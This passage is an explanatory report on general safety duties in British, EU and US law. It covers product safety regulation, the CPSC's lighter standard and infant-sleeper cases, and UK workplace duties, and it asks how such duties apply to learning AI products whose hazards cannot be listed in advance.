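# General safety duties for AI products whose hazards cannot be listed in advance

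## What a general safety duty is and how it is enforced

A general safety duty is a legal duty to supply only safe products, or to run an activity safely, that does not name the hazards to avoid. Product safety law in Britain and the European Union rests on such a duty. It requires producers to sell only safe products, rather than setting a separate rule for each type, such as toasters, prams and phone chargers. Technical standards, tests and recalls determine what "safe" means in practice. This approach suits products that are finished when they leave the factory. Companies already sell toys, cars and chatbots with software that learns its behaviour from data, changes with each update and serves purposes nobody specified in advance, so whether the approach also suits such software is now a practical question.

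In Great Britain, *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* impose the duty. They replaced a general safety requirement in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to their *Explanatory Note*. Northern Ireland has followed the EU's newer law since 13 December 2024, according to the government's guidance, *General product safety regulations*.

### What counts as safe

Under the 2005 Regulations, a product is safe if, in "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Any remaining risk must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for people's health and safety. Every other product is legally a dangerous product. In *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), a consultation that ran from March to June, the Department for Business and Trade proposed keeping this definition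 and applying it to products that businesses buy for their own use as well as to consumer goods.

Foreseeable use includes more than the use stated on the packaging. A chair maker can foresee that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so the chair has to bear their weight. Foreseeable use also covers installation, maintenance and how long people keep the product. Producers must consider children and elderly people in particular, and they are responsible for products that consumers are likely to use, even if they intended those products for someone else.

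The phrase about minimum risk exists because some useful things are hazardous by nature. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut an onion can also cut a finger, so the law allows the sharp edge but not a handle that snaps, which cutting onions does not require. Under the Regulations, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer version is feasible or a safer rival is on sale, which fits a little awkwardly with the word "minimum". The comparison is with what the product's own use requires, so a maker need not match the best product on the market.

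The last part of the definition, acceptable risk, is the hardest to define. A toy that fires metal darts may be as safe as such a toy can be and still be too dangerous to sell. The definition doesn't specify to whom the risk must be acceptable. In practice, the producer decides first, an enforcement officer may disagree later, and a court makes the final decision.

The definition in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is almost identical. In its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), the European Commission interprets "health" to include mental health, with depression, anxiety and poor sleep among its examples, and "product" to include apps and chatbots. British law is less settled on whether software is a product. In *All change for the UK's product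 safety regime* (2026), a note on the consultation, the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the reform to remove any ambiguity.

### From the duty to the recall

Article 5 of the EU Regulation states the duty in one sentence: "Economic operators shall place or make available on the market only safe products." Economic operators include makers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. The British version is worded about as plainly, and breaching it is a crime. In general, no official inspects or approves the product before it goes on sale. The Department for Business and Trade defends this in a companion paper, *The UK's new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework* (2026), as a "broad, outcomes-based approach" that lets producers launch new products sooner and at lower upfront cost.

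The manufacturer therefore has to find the hazards. Article 9 of the EU Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis before sale, record it in technical documentation and keep that file for ten years. Article 6 lists what to consider: the design and packaging, the effect of other products used with it, the warnings, the people likely to use the product, and whether it looks like food or appeals to children. Two newer items, cybersecurity and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", must be considered where the nature of the product requires it. The Commission's guidelines include a model form for the file, with numbered entries where the manufacturer describes each potential risk and the measures taken.

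Few makers of new products need to work all this out alone, because they can use standards, which are technical documents that set requirements and test methods for a type of product. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have confined many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The European Commission described the procedure to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into the standards for the EU AI Act. The Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), whose experts draft the text. The Commission then checks the text against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It may reject a draft but may not write the technical content, which it calls the product of a "private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based".

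A standard that has been through this process is called a harmonised standard. The British equivalent is a designated standard, which the Secretary of State formally recognises but which remains voluntary. The Department for Business and Trade counts around 3,500 designated standards across UK product safety law.

A maker who follows a recognised standard gains the presumption of conformity, which means that under Article 7 authorities must start by assuming the product is safe. The presumption covers only the risks that the standard covers. Suppose a standard for children's night lights deals with electric shock and overheating. A night light that meets it is presumed safe for those two risks. If its plastic star comes off and a toddler chokes on it, the presumption does not apply, because the maker should have found that risk independently of the standard.

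Meeting a standard helps a company in a dispute with a regulator, but the presumption does not bind the authorities, even for the risks it covers. Article 7(3) allows them to act wherever there is evidence that the product is dangerous despite the standard, and regulation 6(4) of the British text does the same.

Where no recognised standard exists, Article 8 lists what to take into account "when available": other European, international and national standards, certification schemes, Commission guidance, codes of practice, the state of the art, reasonable consumer expectations and a few more. The list has no order of priority. A maker in this position gets no presumption that its product is safe, and the Commission expects it, under its guidelines, to show precisely how it has eliminated or reduced each risk it identified.

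For most goods, the maker's own check is the only one before sale, but riskier goods may need more. The UK proposal would let the government set essential safety requirements for certain hazardous products and demand testing, or conformity assessment by an outside body, before they reach the market. Toys are already regulated in roughly this way. A toy maker may certify its own toy if it follows a designated standard, but otherwise must use an outside assessor.

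After a product is sold, public authorities take on part of the work of checking its safety, which is called market surveillance. Officials buy and test products, inspect premises and demand documents. In Britain, local councils do much of this alongside the national regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards. Where reasonable, producers must also sample-test the products they have sold and investigate complaints. They must tell an authority at once if they know a product is unsafe.

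The authorities' powers rise in steps. An officer who reasonably suspects a breach can suspend sales while the product is checked. An officer with reasonable grounds to believe the product is dangerous can order warnings or withdraw it from sale. Recall, which means getting the product back from people's homes, is the last resort. The authority must show that nothing milder would do and that the producer's own efforts are inadequate. It must also give ten days' notice, during which the producer can insist on independent advice about whether the product is dangerous. When a serious risk needs urgent action, the authority only has to show that nothing milder would do.

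Manufacturers can sometimes fix connected products remotely after they are sold. In November 2023 a maker of electric-car chargers told the Office for Product Safety and Standards that its units did not fully meet a legal security requirement. The regulator concluded that consumers were at no risk, let sales continue, and accepted a formal promise to fix the problem by June 2024. The company sent out a software update, which also brought the units sold in the meantime up to standard. It helped a lot that everyone knew exactly which requirement the chargers had missed.

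### Means, outcomes and processes

The main types of safety rule specify a means, an outcome or a process, and a restaurant kitchen has examples of all three. A rule that the fridge must stay at or below 8°C specifies the means, and an inspector can check it with a thermometer. Lawyers often call such rules prescriptive. A rule that the food must be safe to eat specifies the outcome and leaves the method to the cook. A process rule requires the owner to identify the points where food could go bad, plan for them and keep records, but an owner who does all this can still serve unsafe food.

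A general safety duty is outcome-based, but product law also includes many prescriptive and process duties. The requirement to print a batch or serial number on the product is prescriptive. The EU's requirement for an internal risk analysis is a process duty, and so is Article 14, which requires businesses to have internal processes for product safety without prescribing what they should be.

Outcome-based duties also vary in how easily the outcome can be measured. A meter can show whether a product is "no louder than 90 decibels", but deciding whether it is "safe" under the British definition requires a judgement about acceptability that no instrument can make. Much of the disagreement about general duties arises from the need for this judgement.

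### The arguments for and against

The main argument for a general duty is that legislators cannot write specific rules for every product. The Department for Business and Trade says that prescriptive requirements for the risks of every product would inhibit innovation and be "an endless task". In the preamble to their Regulation, the EU's legislators likewise call it "practically impossible" to adopt law for every consumer product that exists or may be developed. A general duty covers a new product as soon as it is invented. UK ministers evidently find this argument persuasive, since they are also considering a similar duty for building products in MHCLG's *Consultation on the General Safety Requirement for Construction Products* (2026).

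Specific rules are not always clearer than a general duty. The UK and the EU have both had laws against products that look like food, such as cupcake-shaped soap. The EU repealed its version in 2023, partly because it had "given rise to controversial interpretation", and made the hazard part of the general safety assessment. The UK proposes to do the same.

The main argument against a general safety duty is that it is so broad that makers cannot tell what the law requires and regulators cannot prove that anyone has broken it. The first problem is worst where there is no standard, because a maker then has only the definition and an unweighted list of considerations, and knows that an official may later disagree about what was acceptable. Standards address the complaint, but writing those 3,500 documents is, in effect, a good part of the endless task of listing hazards. The general duty has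 moved much of that task from legislators to standards committees, which can do it faster and in more detail but still have to know what the hazards are.

E-bike batteries show the delay this can involve. The duty to sell only safe products applied to them from the start, but it did not prevent fatal house fires, often involving batteries used with incompatible conversion kits and chargers. The Office for Product Safety and Standards has since commissioned a fast-track specification from BSI, the national standards body, with publication due in 2026. The duty had an advantage over a closed list, because it gave authorities a legal basis for acting against dangerous batteries before anyone had written a battery rule. But an honest seller could not learn from it which combinations of battery and charger would catch fire.

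Prosecution is hard because the authority must prove to the criminal standard that the product was not safe. Even then, the defendant has a defence if it shows that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. The maximum penalty under the 2005 Regulations is twelve months in prison and a £20,000 fine, and a fine that size would matter little to a large company. According to the Department for Business and Trade, respondents to an earlier review complained that enforcement relied too heavily on criminal offences, and the same review found the enforcement powers fragmented and overlapping. The department wants to add civil fines.

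Safety notices are easier to issue because an officer needs reasonable grounds, not proof, and a producer who appeals on the ground that the product is safe must satisfy the court that it is. But if an authority orders a withdrawal or recall and the product turns out not to be dangerous, the authority must compensate the business for its losses, unless the business's own neglect or default led to the notice. This gives a local council facing a national brand a reason to wait for firmer evidence. A proposal in the UK consultation would ease this problem at the national level by letting the Secretary of State temporarily restrict a product that may pose a serious risk while the evidence is still insufficient. The producer would be expected to supply the missing proof of safety.

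On balance, the objection is serious for products without standards but fairly weak for products with good ones. A general duty therefore works about as well as the system around it finds hazards and writes them down.

### Why a learning system's hazards resist listing

A learning system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from hand-written rules. The chain from duty to recall works less well for such a system because much of the chain depends on listing risks in advance. The maker lists risks in its risk analysis, the standard covers some of them, the presumption applies only to the risks the standard covers, and the test laboratory checks what the standard requires.

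One difficulty is that a chatbot accepts anything a person can type. An engineer can try every setting on a toaster, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, yet the sensible ones are still far too many to test. This would matter less if developers could inspect the rules that turn a message into a reply. In a learning system nobody wrote those rules, so developers mostly have to test a sample of inputs and infer the rest. Sampling is good at finding common failures but much worse at finding rare ones that depend on an unusual phrase or on the fortieth message of a long conversation.

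EU law recognises that software updates can change a product after sale. Under Article 13, someone other than the manufacturer who modifies a product takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change affects safety, was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or raises the level of risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use are exempt. The preamble to the Regulation calls for a new risk assessment when an update substantially modifies a product in a way that affects its safety. The barristers Crowe and Kingham observe in *Product safety reform* that the British government's proposals also treat safety as something that can change over time.

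These provisions work well enough when the person making a change knows what it does. An engineer who raises a heater's maximum temperature knows which part of the risk file to reopen. But retraining a model can change its behaviour on many inputs, including some the developer did not intend to affect. To find out whether the update has created a new hazard, the developer must search for hazards again, with the old list as only a partial guide to where to look.

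The last difficulty is that a general chatbot has no narrow set of uses. Makers normally judge a product's safety against its intended purpose and any misuse they can foresee. This is manageable for a physical object such as a chair, because its shape limits what people can do with it. The same chatbot can draft a letter, explain a prescription or keep a lonely teenager company, and another company may build it into a product that its developer has never seen. The law covers these uses if they are "reasonably foreseeable", but what is foreseeable changes over time. A use that no developer thought of at launch becomes foreseeable once enough people have adopted it and somebody has noticed, and some early users may be harmed before then.

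## Cigarette lighters and infant sleepers under US product safety law

Hazards that nobody has listed are an older problem than software, and in the United States they have arisen with goods as simple as cigarette lighters and baby cushions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, regulates both. Federal law has no direct equivalent of the European duty to sell only safe products. The CPSC can write a mandatory standard for a type of product or act against a particular product that it considers a "substantial product hazard".

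### Standards, reports and recalls

A mandatory standard sets performance or warning requirements, and it is illegal to sell a product that doesn't meet them. Writing one can take years, and the CPSC normally has to weigh the costs against the benefits first. For durable infant products, a 2008 law lets the CPSC adopt mandatory standards that closely follow the industry's voluntary ones but are stricter where that would further reduce the risk of injury.

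Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets the CPSC act against a particular product whether or not a standard covers it. If the product breaks no rule, the CPSC must show that it has a defect and that the defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. Whether the risk is substantial depends partly on how many of the products were sold and how severe the risk is.

The CPSC relies on companies to tell it about such defects. Section 15(b), codified in the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform the Commission" when a product may (1) fail to meet a mandatory standard or a voluntary one on which the CPSC has relied, (2) break another rule or ban that the CPSC enforces, (3) contain a defect that could create a substantial product hazard, or (4) create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*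 defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, but under CPSC guidance it may not wait until somebody gets hurt.

A report does not automatically lead to a recall, which the company and the CPSC usually negotiate. If the company refuses, the CPSC must usually bring a case before an administrative law judge, whose decision either side can appeal to the CPSC's commissioners. A company that loses there can go to federal court. Contested cases are rare, but they can take years. *Leachco Wins Round One* (2024), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, gives the example of a case over magnets sold by Zen Magnets, which began in August 2012 and ended with a mandatory recall in August 2021. When a hazard is imminent, the CPSC can go straight to court, though its head of compliance has told congressional staff that this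 is not quick either.

### The lighter test

In 1985 the CPSC received a petition to make disposable lighters hard for children to use. It later estimated that children under five playing with cigarette lighters had started 5,900 house fires a year in 1986–88, with 170 deaths and 1,150 injuries. The resulting standard, 16 CFR 1210, applies to disposable and novelty lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994.

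The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for cigarette lighters* (2011) mainly requires that a lighter resist operation by at least 85% of a panel of young children. The safety mechanism must also reset itself after every use, so that an adult cannot leave it unlocked. The maker chooses the mechanism. In one design, the user has to push down a metal shield before the spark wheel will turn, which takes more force than most young children can manage. The rule is based on an outcome that testers can measure by counting the children who manage to operate the lighter.

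The Code of Federal Regulations' *Test protocol* sets out how to test a lighter's child resistance. The maker supplies six surrogate lighters, which match the real product but have no fuel and give a signal, such as a noise, instead of a flame. Each panel has 100 children aged 42 to 51 months, about two-thirds of them boys. They work in pairs in a familiar room, often at their own nursery. An adult produces the signal with a lighter hidden behind a sheet of card, then hands each child a lighter and gives them five minutes to do the same. Children who fail then watch the adult operate the lighter in plain view and get another five minutes.

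The testers push the children quite hard. They must encourage any child who stops trying for about a minute. The children may also show each other how the lighter works. If a child objects that a parent said never to touch lighters, the tester has a scripted reply. At the end, the tester asks both children to promise never to try a real lighter.

A lighter passes if no more than 10 of the 100 children operate it and fails if 19 or more do. If 11 to 18 do, the maker must test a second panel, and the lighter passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children operate it. The second panel makes luck less likely to decide a close case.

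The test is tougher than real life in one respect, because few three-year-olds at home get a demonstration and an adult urging them on. But a child at home may have much longer to practise than the test's ten minutes. A lighter can also pass even if 15% of the children can work it, and the CPSC calls these lighters child-resistant rather than childproof.

### Did it reduce fires?

According to the CPSC, house fires involving children of any age playing with lighters fell from 11,100 in 1994 to 6,100 in 1998, and deaths fell from 230 to 130. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because more homes had smoke alarms and fewer people smoked.

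To separate out the effect of the standard, three CPSC researchers, Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, compared children under five with older children, whom the standard was not designed to stop. Smoke alarms and less smoking should have helped both groups about equally. The researchers used fire department reports from 1985–87 and 1997–99. In the earlier period, under-fives started 80 of the cigarette lighter fires and older children started 33, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. In the later period the numbers were 144 and 154, a ratio of 0.94 to 1. (The totals rose only because the later study collected more reports.)

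Dividing the later ratio by the earlier one gives an odds ratio of 0.39, or 0.42 after adjusting for the changing share of young children in the population. By the adjusted figure, under-fives started 58% fewer fires than if their fires had followed the same trend as older children's. Applied to national figures for 1998, this meant about 2,400 fires instead of 5,700. The researchers estimated that the standard prevented 100 deaths and 660 injuries that year. When the CPSC issued the rule in 1993, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 100 deaths a year.

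The estimate is less precise than that match suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.23 to 0.62, which corresponds to a reduction of 38% to 77%. The fire departments were not a random sample, and the researchers worked for the agency that had written the rule. But some likely errors would make the standard look less effective than it was. For instance, if the mechanism also stopped some five-year-olds, the comparison understates its effect. Of the 69 disposable lighters that investigators recovered from fires started by children under five, ten had no child-resistant mechanism and another 13 had one that somebody had disabled.

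I would be hard to design a more convenient problem for a standard.

The lighter standard addressed a single known hazard, a small child making a flame. The CPSC also knew which users to worry about, and makers could test the product with a hundred of them. A lighter in someone's home works the same way as the one that passed the test, and if a maker changes the design in a way that might affect child resistance, the regulations class it as a different model. Disposable lighters also last only two or three months, so child-resistant ones replaced the old ones within a few years without a recall.

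Even so, the standard took nine years to take effect after the petition, with about 100 preventable deaths a year in the meantime. It also left out the multi-purpose lighters that people use for barbecues and fireplaces, because the danger of children playing with them was not evident when work on the standard began. In 1998, children under five started about 800 fires with these lighters, and 20 people died. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Multi-Purpose Lighters* required them to be child-resistant from December 2000.

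### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price, a toy and baby-goods maker owned by Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, and the company sold it for overnight sleep. No other inclined infant sleep product was then on the market, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report based on company documents and interviews.

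Paediatricians already advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs on a firm mattress. In three reports before the launch, Fisher-Price's safety committee raised the need to research how babies would lie in the product, and in October 2008 it rated the design "unacceptable" until the issue was resolved. The company never completed research showing that the angle was safe. It consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, and had parents try the product at home with 62 babies. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the safety committee, later told congressional staff that typically "you don't see research saying things are safe". This is a fair description, since people mostly study known dangers, but it means that nobody may be studying a new product unless its maker does.

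At launch, the Rock 'n Play came under the rules for bassinets and cradles, which set no limit on the sleeping angle. In 2010 the CPSC proposed a limit of five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that the limit would prohibit products that did not pose the risks in question, and that some parents reasonably wanted their babies to sleep at an incline. The CPSC then excluded inclined sleepers from the bassinet standard and told the company that they belonged under a different standard, from ASTM International, a private standards body. The CPSC set no other requirements in the meantime.

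A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee that wrote the new standard. ASTM published it in May 2015, more than five years after the Rock 'n Play's launch, and set the maximum angle at 30 degrees, the same as the product's. CPSC officials told the House staff that ASTM had no written rationale for the number. In early discussions, the committee had apparently started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin, although paediatricians had warned parents against leaving babies asleep in car seats. In Europe, if such a standard had been officially recognised, the product would have had a presumption of conformity for the risk that the committee had misjudged.

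In 2010 Australia's consumer regulator told Fisher-Price that its promotion of its inclined sleeper conflicted with accepted best practice. In 2011 Canadian officials refused to let the company market it as a sleeper. A paediatrician wrote in 2013 that using it as a routine sleeping place was unsafe. Fisher-Price replied that it complied with "all applicable standards", although there was no American standard for inclined sleepers at the time.

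Fisher-Price learned in December 2012 that a baby had died in a Rock 'n Play the year before. By February 2018 the CPSC had 17 deaths on file and had asked the company for a full report. Fisher-Price listed 14 deaths but denied that the product was defective or unreasonably risky, pointing out that many of the cases involved extra bedding or babies who had rolled over. Its consultants calculated that the risk of death was lower than in cribs and bassinets. CPSC officials rejected the comparison, partly because they thought it greatly undercounted the cribs in use, many of which families hand down or buy second-hand. A weakness of section 15(b) is that a company can report the facts and still dispute that they amount to a defect, and the CPSC then has to build its own case.

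The CPSC did not think it had enough data to do so. It commissioned a $248,000 study from Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher. Fisher-Price could have paid for this research before the launch. Mannen's team found that babies' abdominal muscles worked significantly harder on inclined products, so a baby who rolled face down could tire and suffocate sooner than on a flat surface. In September 2019, the team concluded that none of the inclined products it evaluated was safe for sleep.

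By then the sleeper was already off the market, largely because in early 2019 the CPSC accidentally sent the magazine *Consumer Reports* incident data that included product names. Section 6(b) of the Act restricts what the CPSC can publish about a named manufacturer, and an alert in May 2018 had mentioned inclined sleepers only in general. The magazine asked the CPSC for comment on 1 April 2019. On 4 April Fisher-Price offered to stop sales and send existing owners a new warning label, but the CPSC wanted a refund option. The recall followed on 12 April and covered 4.7 million sleepers. The CPSC's announcement cited more than 30 deaths, and the House staff later put the total at more than 50 over the product's ten years on sale. Both figures are for babies who died while using the product, and investigators had not shown that it caused each death.

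In a survey of 376 childcare facilities published a year after the recall, one in ten of those that looked after babies under one said they still used inclined sleepers.

The Rock 'n Play escaped the bassinet standard because its design was different. In June 2021 the CPSC approved a rule to close that gap. According to Consumer Reports' *Letter to House Oversight Committee on Fisher-Price* (2021), the rule would require all unregulated infant products "intended or marketed for sleep" to meet safety standards. Under the rule, a sleep product with no standard of its own has to meet a common one. The rule can cover unfamiliar designs because it applies to a use, infant sleep, whose main dangers doctors already understand. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a product with no particular use.

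### The dispute over Leachco's lounger

Parents may also let a baby sleep in a product that isn't sold for sleep. Leachco, a family business in Oklahoma with about 30 employees, sold around 180,000 Podsters between 2009 and 2022. The Podster is a padded cushion with raised sides for babies who are awake and supervised. Leachco warned parents not to use it for sleep or put it in a crib or bed.

Three babies died in incidents involving a Podster. One was in a crib at a daycare centre, one was in bed between two parents, and one had been asleep and unattended for 45 minutes at a home daycare. In February 2022, after Leachco refused a voluntary recall, the CPSC (2022) brought a case under section 15 to make the company notify and refund buyers.

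The CPSC argued that the cushion's design was defective because caregivers would foreseeably let babies sleep in it, whatever the label said. Tired parents do not like to move a sleeping baby, and the cushion looked harmless. The agency's experts, including Mannen, testified that the soft, curved sides could make it easier for a baby to roll into a position that blocked its breathing and harder to get out. They did not think better warnings would solve the problem.

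Leachco replied that the deaths resulted from misuse it had warned against. Its expert pointed out that no mandatory or voluntary standard covered the Podster's design, that car seats and swings shared many of its features, and that parents without a Podster might use something worse, such as an adult pillow. The expert, who admitted that she had not tested a Podster, also criticised Mannen for relying on studies of products meant for sleep.

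In *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint*, administrative law judge Young (2024) ruled for Leachco. CPSC regulations list 11 factors for deciding whether a product has a defect, including its usefulness, its warnings and foreseeable misuse, but set no threshold for any of them. Young started from the ordinary meaning of "defect" and looked for something wrong with the Podster compared with similar products. The CPSC had not offered a safer lounger or a safer design for comparison. Its witnesses seemed to believe that no infant lounger was safe, which Young considered an argument against the whole category, although the case was against one company.

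Young also relied on the product's record. Parents had probably placed babies on Podsters tens of millions of times, and three babies had died, all in sleeping conditions that posed several other dangers. Young reasoned that if misuse was as common as the CPSC believed, the cushion could not be as dangerous as the agency's experts claimed, and if misuse was rare, the CPSC had not shown a substantial risk to the public.

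This is a strong argument, but the Podster's record is less reassuring relative to its sales. Three deaths among 180,000 Podsters is one for every 60,000 sold, compared with one for every 94,000 for the Rock 'n Play (50 deaths among 4.7 million). Three deaths are too few to give a reliable rate, and parents used the two products differently, so this does not show that the Podster was more dangerous. However, a low death count proves little about the safety of a product with modest sales. Requiring a safer product for comparison also makes a defect hard to prove when every product of that type has the same flaw.

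CPSC staff appealed to the commissioners. Morrison Foerster's *Administrative Judge Sides with Leachco in Action Against CPSC* notes that the commissioners had themselves voted 3–1 to bring the case. Three commissioners then lost their jobs in 2025, a court reinstated them, and they were removed again that July, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*.

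On 16 March 2026 the CPSC dropped the case, a step that Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* (2026) describes as very rare. CPSC's *Order Vacating Initial Decision, Dismissing Complaint and Returning Case to Adjudication* (2026) also cancelled Young's decision, which therefore sets no precedent, and took no position on whether the Podster was defective. However, *Oklahoma baby products company vindicated after four-year fight*, by Leachco's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, describes the dismissal as all but an admission of defeat.

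The order's main reason is that the CPSC now has a standard. In October 2024, three months after Young's ruling, the agency issued a rule for infant support cushions, with requirements for firmness and side angles and a maximum incline of ten degrees. Leachco does not dispute that the rule would cover a Podster made today. An inspector could now check one with measuring equipment, without proving a defect. But the rule applies only to cushions made on or after 5 May 2025, and the CPSC does not know how many older Podsters are still in use.

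## Workplace duties in Britain and the United States

In the Leachco case, the CPSC had to prove that a cushion was defective, and it dropped the case after four years. British workplace law puts more of the burden of proof on the company. The *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* requires employers to keep people safe but does not list the dangers. Once prosecutors show that someone faced a real risk, the employer has to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors and courts have applied this duty for half a century, which gives it a longer record than the general duties in product law. The United States has had a general duty for employers since 1970, but it covers only "recognized" hazards.

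### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

By 1970 British workplace law consisted of nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, divided among seven inspectorates. The government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review them. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), concluded that the system's most basic defect was too much law. Legislators had mostly written the rules in response to past accidents, and new technology kept making them outdated. The rules dealt with guards and ladders more than with how a firm organised its work, and they left out millions of people whose workplaces fitted none of the categories.

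Robens also thought that detailed rules made managers careless, because a manager who has a rulebook and expects an inspector may come to see safety as the inspector's job. The report identified apathy as the most common cause of accidents and recommended that the people who create risks take the main responsibility for controlling them. The sociologists Theo Nichols and Peter Armstrong disputed this explanation in *Safety or Profit* (1973), arguing that workers got hurt because they were under pressure to keep production going. If they were right, giving managers more discretion could lead to more injuries.

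Parliament largely followed Robens. Section 2 of the Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business might put at risk, such as customers and neighbours. Section 3 has proved broad enough to cover counter-terrorism policing, which the Act's drafters probably did not have in mind. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Campaigners later used these duties as a model for an online duty of care.

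Section 6 applies to those who design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work. They must make it as safe as is reasonably practicable, test it, and tell users how to operate it safely. If they later learn of a serious risk, they must send out revised information. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, where reasonably practicable, to remove or reduce them. No American rule required Fisher-Price to do such research before it launched the Rock 'n Play.

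The Act still allows for detailed rules. Ministers can make regulations under it, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve codes of practice. Ignoring an approved code counts against an employer in court unless the employer shows that it met the duty in some other way. Harmonised standards work roughly in reverse, since following one gives a manufacturer a presumption in its favour. Operators of offshore oil platforms and some other major hazards must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the operation is safe enough.

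### How much safety is reasonably practicable

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act, and its usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground road gave way. The Coal Board argued that propping up every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal considered this the wrong comparison, since some roads needed no props. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the burden of averting it.

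Suppose a factory has a press with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing its operator. A guard that lasts ten years would cut the chance to 1 in 20,000. On average, the guard would prevent 10 × (1/2,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.0045 deaths over its life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, which is roughly the value British government economists use, the benefit is 0.0045 × £2 million = £9,000. (A real assessment would add the injuries that the guard prevents.)

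If the guard costs £6,000, which is less than the benefit, the employer has to buy it. If it costs £20,000, or 2.2 times the benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the employer probably still has to buy it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If it costs £200,000, or 22 times the benefit, the employer can almost certainly refuse, though it should look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

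No statute or court has fixed how far costs must exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross. In evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested that costs of up to three times the benefits could be justified for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. With a factor of three, the factory would have to pay up to £27,000 for the guard. An employer that is short of money still has the same duty.

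Most employers never do this calculation. They follow accepted good practice for their trade, and inspectors normally check them against it. When a hazard is new, there may be no good practice to follow, and the numbers for the calculation are also hardest to find. The estimate for the press relies on years of accidents with similar machines. An employer who does not know that a hazard exists will put the risk at zero, which makes any precaution look disproportionate.

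### Who has to prove what

*R v Chargot* (2008) settled what prosecutors have to prove. Shaun Riley died in 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over on a Lancashire site and its load buried him. Nobody saw the accident, and the companies involved argued that the prosecution should have to identify what they had done wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that prosecutors had only to prove that the employer had failed to achieve the result the Act requires, which meant showing that a worker had faced a material risk. A fatal accident at work will usually be enough to show this.

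A British employer can breach the duty without an accident happening. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London after inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in its cooling system. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone outside the building had inhaled the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was itself a risk. Inspectors can also order an employer to fix a breach or, where there is a risk of serious injury, to stop the activity.

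Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, once prosecutors have proved the risk, the accused must prove on the balance of probabilities that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This standard is lower than the one prosecutors must meet. A lawyer writing in the health and safety magazine SHP (2023) calls the section widely misunderstood and starts from it when clients ask whether they have done enough.

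Criminal laws rarely make the accused prove something so central to the case. An MP asked the government to reverse the rule in February 1975, less than a year after the Act passed. According to Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof* (1975), the minister, Harold Walker, replied that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable, because the duty required them to. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2002 that the rule was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers know far more than prosecutors about what they could have done. Most software companies also know far more than prosecutors about the precautions they could have taken.

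The European Commission challenged Britain's cost test at the European Court of Justice, arguing that an EU directive made employers responsible for all harm to workers except where it resulted from unforeseeable or exceptional events. On that view, an employer could not defend itself by saying that a precaution was too expensive. The court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive. Britain's win was fairly narrow, since the court relied on this failure of proof and did not endorse the test in *Edwards*.

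In Britain, the penalties are also heavier than those for unsafe consumer products. Elliott and Appleby explain in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the maximum punishment under the Act was originally an unlimited fine. A 2008 law allowed prison sentences for most offences. A large manufacturer that sells a dangerous toaster faces a maximum fine of £20,000 under the 2005 product regulations, but it could be fined many times that if it let the same toaster injure someone in its canteen.

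### The American general duty clause

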